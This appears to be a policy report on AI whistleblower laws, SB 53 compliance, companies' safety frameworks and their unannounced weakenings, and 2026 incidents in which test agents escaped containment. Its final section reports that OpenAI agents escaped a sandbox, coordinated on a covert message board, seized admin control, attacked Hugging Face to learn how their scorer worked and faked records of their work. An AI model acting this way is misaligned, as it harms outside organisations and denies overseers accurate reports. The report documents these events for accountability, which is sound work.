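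Suppose a product engineer who works on the payment page comes across old messages showing that colleagues left a failed safety test out of the transparency report. She is probably not a covered employee. But the omission may violate SB 53, so section 1102.5 protects her if she reports it to her manager or a government agency. She can also call the attorney general's hotline, which must keep her identity confidential during the first review. If she had instead read that the model behaved alarmingly in a way that no rule required the company to report, neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 would protect her. She therefore has to judge which kind of problem she has found before she mentions it to anyone. Luskin suggests that California's common law on wrongful dismissal may still help employees in her position.

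The fourth person resigned in the spring and wants to tell a newspaper what he saw. SB 53 would not protect him, even if the danger is imminent. The company can no longer fire him, but it can sue him for breach of confidentiality. SB 53's limits on contracts protect reports to officials and to people inside the company. An exit agreement that forbade public criticism but allowed reports to the attorney general would therefore seem to comply with SB 53, though other laws might restrict it. SB 53 also does not mention former employees, so it is uncertain whether it would protect him even if he went to the attorney general instead.

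The fourth request in the 2024 letter was about people like him, and California did not grant it. Legislators had reason to hesitate because a right to publish secrets could also cover details of how to misuse a model. But they could have allowed disclosure to the press only after officials had failed to act, which is close to what the letter asked for and to what European law allows.

### New York, Illinois and Europe

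The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 protected employees and contractors, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law relies on the state's general whistleblower law instead, the Public Press reports. That general law is broader than California's AI rules in two respects. It protects former employees and many independent contractors as well as current employees. It also lets them report "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" with no minimum number of victims. The Institute for Law & AI notes that significant harm to one person can be enough.

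Wiener has said that SB 53 was the first law he knew of to protect reports of unsafe practices that might be legal, but New York already protected them. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* calls California's law "the high-water mark" among the states. That description fits its anonymous channel and quarterly reports to directors, which New York's general law does not require, but California's rules on who may speak and about what are narrower than New York's. If the product engineer worked in the same company's New York office, she could safely report the alarming behaviour to her supervisor.

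Since January 2025, Illinois's general Whistleblower Act has also covered reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. Once SB 315's duties begin, employees there will be able to report breaches of the bill as violations of state law.

The EU's AI Act relies on a general whistleblower directive from 2019, which has applied to reports of AI Act violations since 2 August 2026. The directive covers employees, former employees, contractors, shareholders, volunteers and job applicants. It also protects relatives who might suffer retaliation at work, which the Institute for Law & AI thinks is important in the Bay Area, where couples often both work in AI. It protects people who go to the press if they first reported the problem and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger.

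The EU's whistleblower directive covers breaches of the law, not dangers in general. This limit matters less than it would in America, because the AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger can itself be a breach. The AI Office opened an online tool for anonymous reports in November 2025, before the directive's protection applied to them. Because the directive works through each member state's national law, it may do little for someone whose employer dismisses them in San Francisco.

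### The federal bill

Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies in every state. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that these workers could report security weaknesses that might let others steal AI technology, violations of federal law on AI, and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. Luskin prefers the bill to SB 53 because it does not require a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, sets out full remedies, and does not let companies force whistleblowers into arbitration.

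In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if one senator objects. The bill was still pending in early November. The Great American AI Act, a draft that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, also contained whistleblower protections, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. Neither has become law.

The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it, and Grassley's party will be in the minority. But the bill has supporters in both parties, and protecting employees from dismissal is easier to agree on than whether to override state laws.

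| | Who it protects | Does it cover a danger that breaks no law? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | Yes, if the risk is catastrophic | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | All employees | No | In force |
| New York general law | Employees, former employees and many contractors | Yes | In force |
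| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | Yes | In force |
| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, former employees, contractors and others | No | Has applied to the AI Act since 2 August 2026 |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees, former employees and contractors | Yes | Pending in the Senate |

### Cases so far

In January 2026, the month SB 53 took effect, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections played no part. Sayidali and colleagues treat the case as a warning to everyone still at the company, but the public evidence doesn't show which account is true. SB 53 would probably not help her either way, because harm to children from a chatbot can be serious without being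 a catastrophic risk. She would need to show that she had reported a violation of some law.

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued the company and SpaceX in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Kim says his supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected his requests for safety measures on the chatbot Grok and fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. The companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment, and the claims remain allegations.

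SB 53 was not yet in force when Kim lost his job, so his case rests on older California law, which requires him to link his warnings to a violation. This may explain the strange argument in his complaint that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", from encouraging discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. Under SB 53, a covered employee could simply argue that the danger was catastrophic. If the court accepts Kim's reasoning, the older law would protect many more AI employees than its critics believe.

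Other employees have resigned and spoken publicly. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, left in September 2026, before his equity had vested, and warned that AI could kill all humans, according to NDTV. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that after an Anthropic employee put the chance of this at 10 per cent, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX voiced support for an industrywide slowdown. An opinion like this gives a regulator nothing to investigate. It also reveals no company secrets, so the employee has little need of a whistleblower law unless an exit agreement forbids criticism.

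People with more specific information can get help from The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers from large technology companies, or from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which focuses on AI. The Initiative also campaigns for stronger laws, including a right to go public about imminent threats.

By early December 2026, no lawsuit under SB 53's whistleblower chapter was publicly known, and neither was any official count of reports made under it or through the AI Office's tool. Reports through both channels are confidential, so some may have been made. The California attorney general must produce the first annual report on employees' disclosures from 1 January 2027. It will contain only anonymised totals, which may be hard to interpret. A low number could mean that companies are behaving well, employees are afraid, or few employees know whether the law covers them.

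The reports may also lead to no action. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks no law, that Cal OES has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and that no federal agency has established authority over these risks. In its 2025 comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, the Institute suggested a dedicated government hotline or office for AI whistleblowers. SB 53 instead uses the existing hotline, which takes calls about all kinds of corporate wrongdoing. A risk assessor who calls it about a pathogen needs to reach someone who understands the test results and knows which official could act on them.

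## What have the published safety documents shown?

Under SB 53, companies write most of the commitments that an employee could report them for breaking. Anthropic was the first major developer to publish its compliance plan, on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). xAI (2025) followed within two weeks with a framework that it says "complies with" the law. On 28 May 2026, almost five months after the law took effect, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it names as its framework under California law.

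Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a voluntary safety policy in addition to the framework the law requires. Anthropic said in December 2025 that it would use its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law, while its older Responsible Scaling Policy would stay voluntary and could go further. OpenAI calls its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and says it includes practices beyond what the law requires. The voluntary policies give the public more to read, but SB 53's fines for broken promises apply only to the legal frameworks. To penalize a company for breaking a promise that appears only in its voluntary policy, the attorney general would probably have to show that the company had misled the public.

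### How the frameworks compare with the law

SB 53 requires a framework to describe ten matters. The table compares four developers on five of them, using their voluntary policies as well as their legal documents. Most of the wording comes from Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026), which collects the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks. The criticisms come mainly from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI.

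| Matter in SB 53 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | Risk tiers that reviewers criticised as qualitative | Levels called High and Critical, which reviewers want made measurable | Capability levels, one of which compares AI progress with "historical rates" | A test score in December 2025, general criteria since June 2026 |
| Response to a crossed threshold | Delay if necessary, but only while Anthropic has a significant lead | Safeguards, which OpenAI may adjust if a rival releases a comparable model without them | Since 2025, the added risk compared with rivals' models may influence the decision | Reviewers found no procedure linking thresholds to releases |
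| Outside assessment | External review and commitments to third-party audits | Third-party evaluation at OpenAI's discretion | Reviewers asked for an independent audit | Weakened its promise of external safety testing in August 2025 |
| Internal governance | Highest grade in the index, a B | Leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group | Reviewers could not tell which body can halt a release | Reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team |
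| Account of revisions | Changelogs, and marked-up copies for most revisions of the voluntary policy | Twelve-item list in 2025 | Bulleted list in April 2026 | None for any revision |

All four companies say something about most of these matters. That may be enough to comply, since the law requires a company to describe its approach. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, has published a template that developers could start from, which marks the parts that come from SB 53 and those that come from the European Code of Practice.

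The frameworks differ more in whether an outsider could show that a company had broken one. xAI's December 2025 framework contained an unusually exact commitment, to keep "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2" on MASK, a public test of whether a model lies under pressure. Anyone with access to the model could run the test. The bar was very low, since a model could lie almost half the time and still pass, but readers could see that. In June 2026 xAI replaced the commitment with risk criteria "incorporating a margin of security". The criteria don't state the size of the margin, so an outsider can't show that xAI has failed to leave one.

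Google DeepMind made a similar change in 2025 and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. One of its thresholds, for models that accelerate AI research, had referred to progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The new version compares progress with "historical rates" and gives no multiple or period.

Anthropic used to promise a sampling-based audit of its security controls and independent tests by experts with a reputation in the industry. It now covers the subject in its compliance framework, where it describes the controls as "regularly tested and independently reviewed". That wording doesn't specify how often the controls are tested or who tests them.

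Readers can check commitments about dates and publications most easily. Anthropic has committed to issuing a Risk Report every three to six months and to explaining any material change to its compliance framework in a published changelog within 30 days. Commitments about how dangerous a model may become, or how the company will respond, are much harder to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that safety frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically lack explicit numerical limits on risk. It adds that few outsiders have assessed whether companies comply with their own frameworks.

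SB 53 may even have led Microsoft to loosen one promise. In February 2026, the company went from promising to discuss improvements to its framework every six months to doing so at least every twelve, saying the change was "to align with regulatory obligations". Both SB 53 and the European Code ask for a yearly review. California could still demand more. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Singer and colleagues, lists how detailed frameworks should be among the choices the state faces as it implements the law.

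### What the system cards told the public

Companies describe what they intend to do in frameworks and report test results in system cards. The most important news so far concerned Critical, the level above High for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached that level (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*). On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI called Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity, and it began a limited release two days later.

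The public therefore had almost four weeks' warning, although SB 53 would have let OpenAI wait until the day of release. The rating also affected what people could use. OpenAI reserved Astra's full cyber abilities for a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

The UK's AI Security Institute then independently tested a pre-release version of Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's protective filters switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment through their software suppliers without being asked to. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, was 6.3 per cent, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. These results support OpenAI's claim that Astra is considerably more dangerous than its predecessors. They do not confirm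 the Critical rating, because the institute measured how often the model attacked unprompted, not whether it met OpenAI's definition.

Anthropic's disclosures about chemical and biological weapons are harder to check. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The admission is valuable because it shows that public safety depends on the safeguards working. Outsiders cannot easily confirm the judgment about the threshold, because a full account of the tests might help someone build a weapon.

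According to the changelog that Zhu reproduces, Anthropic also revised its compliance framework's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons on 8 June, a day before its statements about Mythos 5, "to better track the threat model of concern". The entry does not indicate whether the revision made the threshold easier or harder to cross. Anthropic has withdrawn the earlier versions of the framework from its website, so readers can't compare the texts. The timing does not show that Anthropic changed the threshold to let the model pass, and its voluntary policy may record a parallel change. But knowing only that the model was below the threshold is much less informative if the threshold has just changed.

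### The first alleged breach

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came in the law's second month. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated High for cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the complaint of the Midas Project, a watchdog group. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had promised in its Preparedness Framework to add safeguards to models with that rating, to protect against their acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities, and that it had released the model without them.

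OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and was relying on substitute measures.

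The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, by then at Encode, wrote after reading the documents that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

The legal question is whether OpenAI explained its framework or changed it. If the safety report only explained what the rule already meant, OpenAI did nothing wrong by skipping the safeguards, provided it was right about the model's autonomy. If the report added a new condition, OpenAI changed a commitment on the day it became inconvenient, and SB 53 would have required it to publish the modified framework with its reasons if the change was material. In either case, OpenAI's main defence depends on its own unclear drafting and would have been weaker if the rule had been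 plainly worded.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. As of early December 2026, the office was not known to have taken any public action on the complaint. A coalition of attorneys general from 15 states did press OpenAI later in the year about a different matter, the July break-in at Hugging Face, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

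The Midas complaint came about much as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). The group expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. The Midas Project could make its accusation because OpenAI had published both the rule and the model's rating. But outsiders could not settle the dispute, since that depends on test results and internal judgments about autonomy.

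### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its most criticised change of 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under version 2.2, the company had promised not to train models above a certain level of ability until it had put a stronger security standard in place, and to pause training if necessary. Under version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, it instead promises to delay development if it cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" over its competitors.

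Anthropic argued that a company acting alone should make commitments that are "difficult but still achievable", and that the industry would have to address the larger risks together. According to *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy With Risk Reports*, the company also committed to recurring risk reports, review by outside experts and a public roadmap of safety work. These give outsiders more information, but they are a poor substitute for a promise to stop.

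The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause, some of them by making their conduct depend on competitors. One comment called this "moving goalpost". Meta had promised not to release a model that its tests placed at high risk. In April 2026 it changed the rule to allow release once it had reduced the risk to a moderate level.

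Critics of SB 53 can argue that its fines encourage vague promises, and the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute shows how useful an unclear rule can be. But competition explains Anthropic's removal of its pledge better than that incentive does, and Anthropic's own reasons support this explanation. The pledge was in the voluntary policy, which Anthropic had already separated from its legal framework, so removing it did little to reduce the company's exposure to fines under SB 53.

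The main reply to the critics is that the public can see when a company changes its published commitments. When SB 53 was about to take effect, Anthropic wrote that the law "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months afterwards it abandoned one, publishing a long explanation, and journalists covered the decision. The publicity brought criticism but no reversal, and in July the institute's reviewers were still asking Anthropic to restore the pledge.

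Anthropic's 2026 change was also less sudden than the coverage suggested. In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it could not meet its own safety procedures. In October 2024 it replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" while it prepared the safeguards for its next safety level. Zhu found no mention of this replacement in Anthropic's account of the revision. Version 2.2 still included a pause on training, but it was narrower than the original pledge, so Anthropic had already dropped part of its commitment before 2026.

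### How many changes go unannounced

Zhu measured how often this happens by splitting the frameworks into individual commitments and tracing them through twelve revisions. A change counted as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firm it was, what the company would disclose or what the consequences would be. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

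Meta's changelog disclosed its new rule for high-risk models by giving both the old measure and the new one. Microsoft disclosed its change only in part. Its note about aligning its schedule with regulation disclosed that the timing had changed, but not that reviews had become less frequent. In 2025, OpenAI weakened a commitment to "continue to enable external research and government access", keeping only a clause on third-party evaluation at OpenAI's discretion. None of the twelve items in its list of changes mentioned this.

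Companies published accounts of eight of the twelve revisions. These eight contained 392 material changes. The companies fully identified 140 of them, gave only the general subject of another 134, and gave no useful indication of the remaining 118. Readers therefore could not fully identify 64 per cent of the changes from the accounts, or 30 per cent if a general mention counts as identification. Zhu leaves the other four revisions, all xAI's, out of the rate because xAI published no account of them. Counting their 88 changes as unannounced would raise the 64 per cent to 71.

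Companies also loosened commitments far more often than they tightened them. Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 75 per cent weakened, removed or relocated one. Zhu judged the direction of each change, not its merit, and a company may have had good reason to drop an impractical rule. Companies failed to fully identify 70 per cent of the weakenings and 52 per cent of the strengthenings. That difference almost disappears if a general mention counts, so companies seem to be vaguer about weakenings but about as likely to mention them.

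These figures may be unreliable because Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models to do the first sorting and to check it, although Anthropic's policies were among the documents, and no other person coded the changes independently. The models' classifications matched well on whether a commitment had become weaker, but less well on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part, so the 64 per cent figure is less reliable than the 75 per cent.

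Anthropic has also shown that the problem is easy to fix, by publishing redlines (copies with every edit marked) for five revisions of its voluntary policy. Zhu traced one of these revisions in full and found that the redline marked all five material changes, while Anthropic's written summaries alone would have left readers unsure about two. But Anthropic did not publish a redline for version 3.0, its largest recent revision, and readers could not fully identify 58 of the 86 changes, despite an account of about 14,000 words.

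SB 53 requires a company to publicly justify a material change to its framework, but not to list the commitments that changed. Zhu proposes requiring such a list, and a redline would be enough. xAI may not have met the existing requirement. It revised its framework on 30 June 2026, six months after SB 53 took effect. Zhu counted 44 material changes in the new version but found no published account of the revision. If the changes were material under the law, xAI had to publish a justification by the end of July. Zhu doesn't accuse xAI of a violation, and the law doesn't define "material".

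### Has the law raised the scores?

There is little evidence so far that mandatory disclosure has made companies more open. Zhu compared revisions to safety documents from before and after 1 January 2026 and found that the share of changes readers could not fully identify rose from 60 to 67 per cent. The comparison is a poor test of SB 53, because more than a third of the later changes were in Anthropic's voluntary policy, which is exempt from the law's duty to justify changes.

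The latest Foundation Model Transparency Index came out in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, so it can serve only as a baseline. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on whether their disclosures met each of 100 indicators. The average score was 40, according to aicatnews' *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, down from 58 in the 2024 edition. The researchers made several indicators more demanding and scored four companies, including xAI and DeepSeek, for the first time (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025), which may explain some of the fall. Many of the indicators also cover matters that SB 53 does not address, such as the resources used to build a model.

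The Future of Life Institute's index allows a rough comparison because it has two editions, from December 2025 and July 2026. Reviewers graded each company in six areas, using 37 indicators, public documents and a survey of the companies. They chose their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades. In July, no company scored above a C+ overall. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports scores of 2.66 out of a possible 4.3 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, and failing grades for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. For safety frameworks alone, the institute's published grades ranged from a B- for Anthropic to two Fs.

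The panel was not neutral about regulation, since one of its seven members is the president of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, and several others have warned publicly about AI risk. Its grades are still useful for comparing editions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Both companies had published new frameworks between editions, so publication alone doesn't explain either result. Mistral came last although it is based in the European Union, which has stricter rules than California.

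The reviewers noticed that the approaching deadlines in America and Europe led Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to publish fuller frameworks. The new documents still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear account of who makes decisions. SB 53 requires neither numerical thresholds nor independent audits, so a company could fully comply with the law and still receive the same grade.

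## Who found out first when AI agents broke into real systems in 2026?

Frameworks and system cards contain what a company has chosen to publish. In 2026, AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into other organisations' computer systems. No company had planned to announce these break-ins, so they are a better test than those documents of who notices when something goes wrong and how quickly the news spreads. In the best-documented case, the victim found out first, then the public, then the developer.

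### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack began during a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack, according to the company's first statement (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI gave the models exercises in breaking into software and switched off the filters that normally block such work. The agents were supposed to work without internet access, but they got out through a flaw in a service that supplied them with software packages. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data. They ran their own code on its production systems and copied four private code repositories.

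Hugging Face detected the intrusion, cut the agents off on 13 July, and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. It did not say whose agent it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes how the company found out. On 19 July a monitoring tool detected unusual activity in OpenAI's research network, where agents had taken control of a cluster of machines. The activity was separate from the attack on Hugging Face, and at first nothing suggested a connection. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while dealing with its break-in, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server.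 Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail in the account OpenAI gave at a security conference on 5 August.

OpenAI told the public on 21 July that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That is true of the activity on 19 July, but a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had caught the attack on Hugging Face by itself. It had needed Hugging Face's help to recognise that its own agents were responsible.

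### The warnings OpenAI already had

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble for weeks. On 12 May, an agent that could not get a file during training left a note for other agents in the package service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into an improvised message board. Around 26 May, 46 days before the attack, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using the board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.

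On 27 June a monitoring tool reported suspicious activity in the research network. The responders traced it to a hacking test and saw that the agents were using the package service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after heavy traffic from the agents crashed the service, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, blocked the routes they knew about and reported the flaw to the software's maker the next day. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had built a new message board and were back on the internet.

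Some employees had seen the behaviour, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response, who had the authority to stop the tests, did not know about the message board or understand its significance at that time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Companies seldom volunteer this kind of detail, which makes the dates more believable, but the explanation of why the tests continued is still OpenAI's own.

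The technical report also says that on two days in May, OpenAI's agents used Hugging Face credentials that other people had accidentally exposed on the web. OpenAI says it has no evidence linking the later May episode to the July attack. The company was still tracking down everything involved after 20 July. It believed it had shut down all work with the model family mainly responsible by 23 July, but it found another version in use and shut it down on 29 July.

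### What the outside investigators could see

METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day as OpenAI's report. Two METR employees and one researcher from Redwood Research, which also works on AI safety, had spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

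The investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI then supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of them duplicates, from agents that had used the board. Rather than trust that OpenAI's selection was sufficient, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity.

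METR's findings changed the public account in three ways.

The first was scale. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent acted as organiser and handed out hundreds of assignments.

METR also corrected OpenAI's account of the motive. OpenAI's July statement said the agents had broken in to get the test's solutions, but METR found that they had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up the board. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, which the test's designers had included by mistake. The agents wrongly believed the automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject any improperly obtained answer, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked.

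The third finding was that agents did extensive research into falsifying the records of what they had done. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained faked results. All of the fakes METR found were small trials that were easy to spot, but it could not rule out having missed better ones.

OpenAI had the same records and could have reported all this itself. METR's contribution was to let people outside the company read the evidence and say how complete it was. But the arrangement had limits that OpenAI set or agreed with METR:

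- The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, so the warnings in May and the events of 19 July were out of scope.
- The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, how far the security breach went, or how well the company had responded.
- OpenAI could remove confidential information and allowed only thirty word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning. METR says it marked every place where something important to its conclusions was missing.

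METR also says it knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. It says this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Copies of the same model made up about 5 per cent of the attackers. METR found that the model often sided with the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. METR saw no sign that the model was lying but was not confident it would have noticed.

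Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode, who praised the report but said it barely touched on OpenAI's "organizational failures". He is right about the gap, because although METR checked what the agents did, the account of what OpenAI's staff knew, and when, comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

### The other break-ins

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that their models had escaped containment. It warned, rightly as it turned out, that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and others did not mean that nothing had happened there.

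Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during hacking tests, starting in April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set up the tests wrongly, and that harmful code published by one model ran on 15 systems. The announcement came nine days after OpenAI's, though that does not show that OpenAI's prompted it. By September, according to Mission Local, Meta had also made public that its systems had accessed an outside organisation without authorisation. Google confirmed its case only after a press report, about four months after the event.

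Reuters also exposed a second OpenAI case in September, linking the company to agents that had hijacked a German website in May, Mission Local reports. The longest reporting delay with exact dates involved the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The break-in happened on 18 June, and the Australian government was not told until 10 September.

The table counts each delay from the start of the break-in.

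| Break-in | When it happened | Who learned of it, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | 2 days at most |
| | | The public, from Hugging Face, on 16 July | 5 days |
| | | OpenAI, that its own agents were probably responsible, on 20 July | 9 days |
| | | The public, from OpenAI, on 21 July | 10 days |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | The Australian government, on 10 September | 84 days |
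| Anthropic's three | From April | The public, from Anthropic, on 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| German website | May | The public, from Reuters, in September | More than 3 months |
| Google's case | 2026 | The public, from the press and then Google | About 4 months |

A company that reports a break-in long after it happened may have discovered it late rather than kept it secret the whole time. OpenAI took nine days to link its agents to the Hugging Face attack, even though the attack was already in the news. When a developer searches old records after one incident and finds others, the delay in reporting them partly reflects poor monitoring.

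Hugging Face was also an unusually capable victim, because it is an AI company with its own security team and used its own AI models to reconstruct the attack. The owner of an ordinary website may not notice an intruder, and even Hugging Face did not identify the developer in its announcement. OpenAI said on 28 July that its agents had also used accounts on four other services during the attack, and that it was notifying them. OpenAI's August report still refers to one of these services only as "Organization 1".

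KQED points out that California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but that companies had no comparable duty to tell the public when their own AI did the hacking.

### Was a report due under SB 53?

If the attack on Hugging Face was a critical safety incident under SB 53, OpenAI had to report it to Cal OES by 4 August, 15 days after it linked the attack to its agents. Nobody is known to have been hurt and the damage was far from catastrophic, so the attack could qualify only under the law's clause on models that deceive their developer.

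Soon after the attack, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined this clause's conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. Evidence published since then makes the answer less clear.

- *Did the models deceive OpenAI to get round its controls or monitoring?* Arnold and Llerena noted in July that nobody outside knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR has since found that they did. OpenAI could reply that the agents escaped by exploiting software flaws, and that they faked records only to fool a test scorer, which is not a safety control. But a developer also relies on such records to see what its agents have done.
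- *Did it happen outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour?* Probably. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, and it had not set out to make its agents falsify records or attack another company. KQED's statement that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running is therefore too broad.
- *Did it show a materially increased catastrophic risk?* This is the hardest condition to meet. Arnold and Llerena stress that the attack caused limited financial harm and no injuries, a long way from 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. On the other side, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight is one of the kinds of conduct in the law's definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI's own report calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, and says it shows "a critical shift in the security landscape".

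A company could reasonably argue that the third condition was not met, so SB 53 probably did not clearly require a report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state agency Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. He spoke 16 days before METR published its evidence of concealment. Arnold and Llerena's main criticism is that the law makes a company establish facts, such as whether its model was deceptive, that a report should help the government find out.

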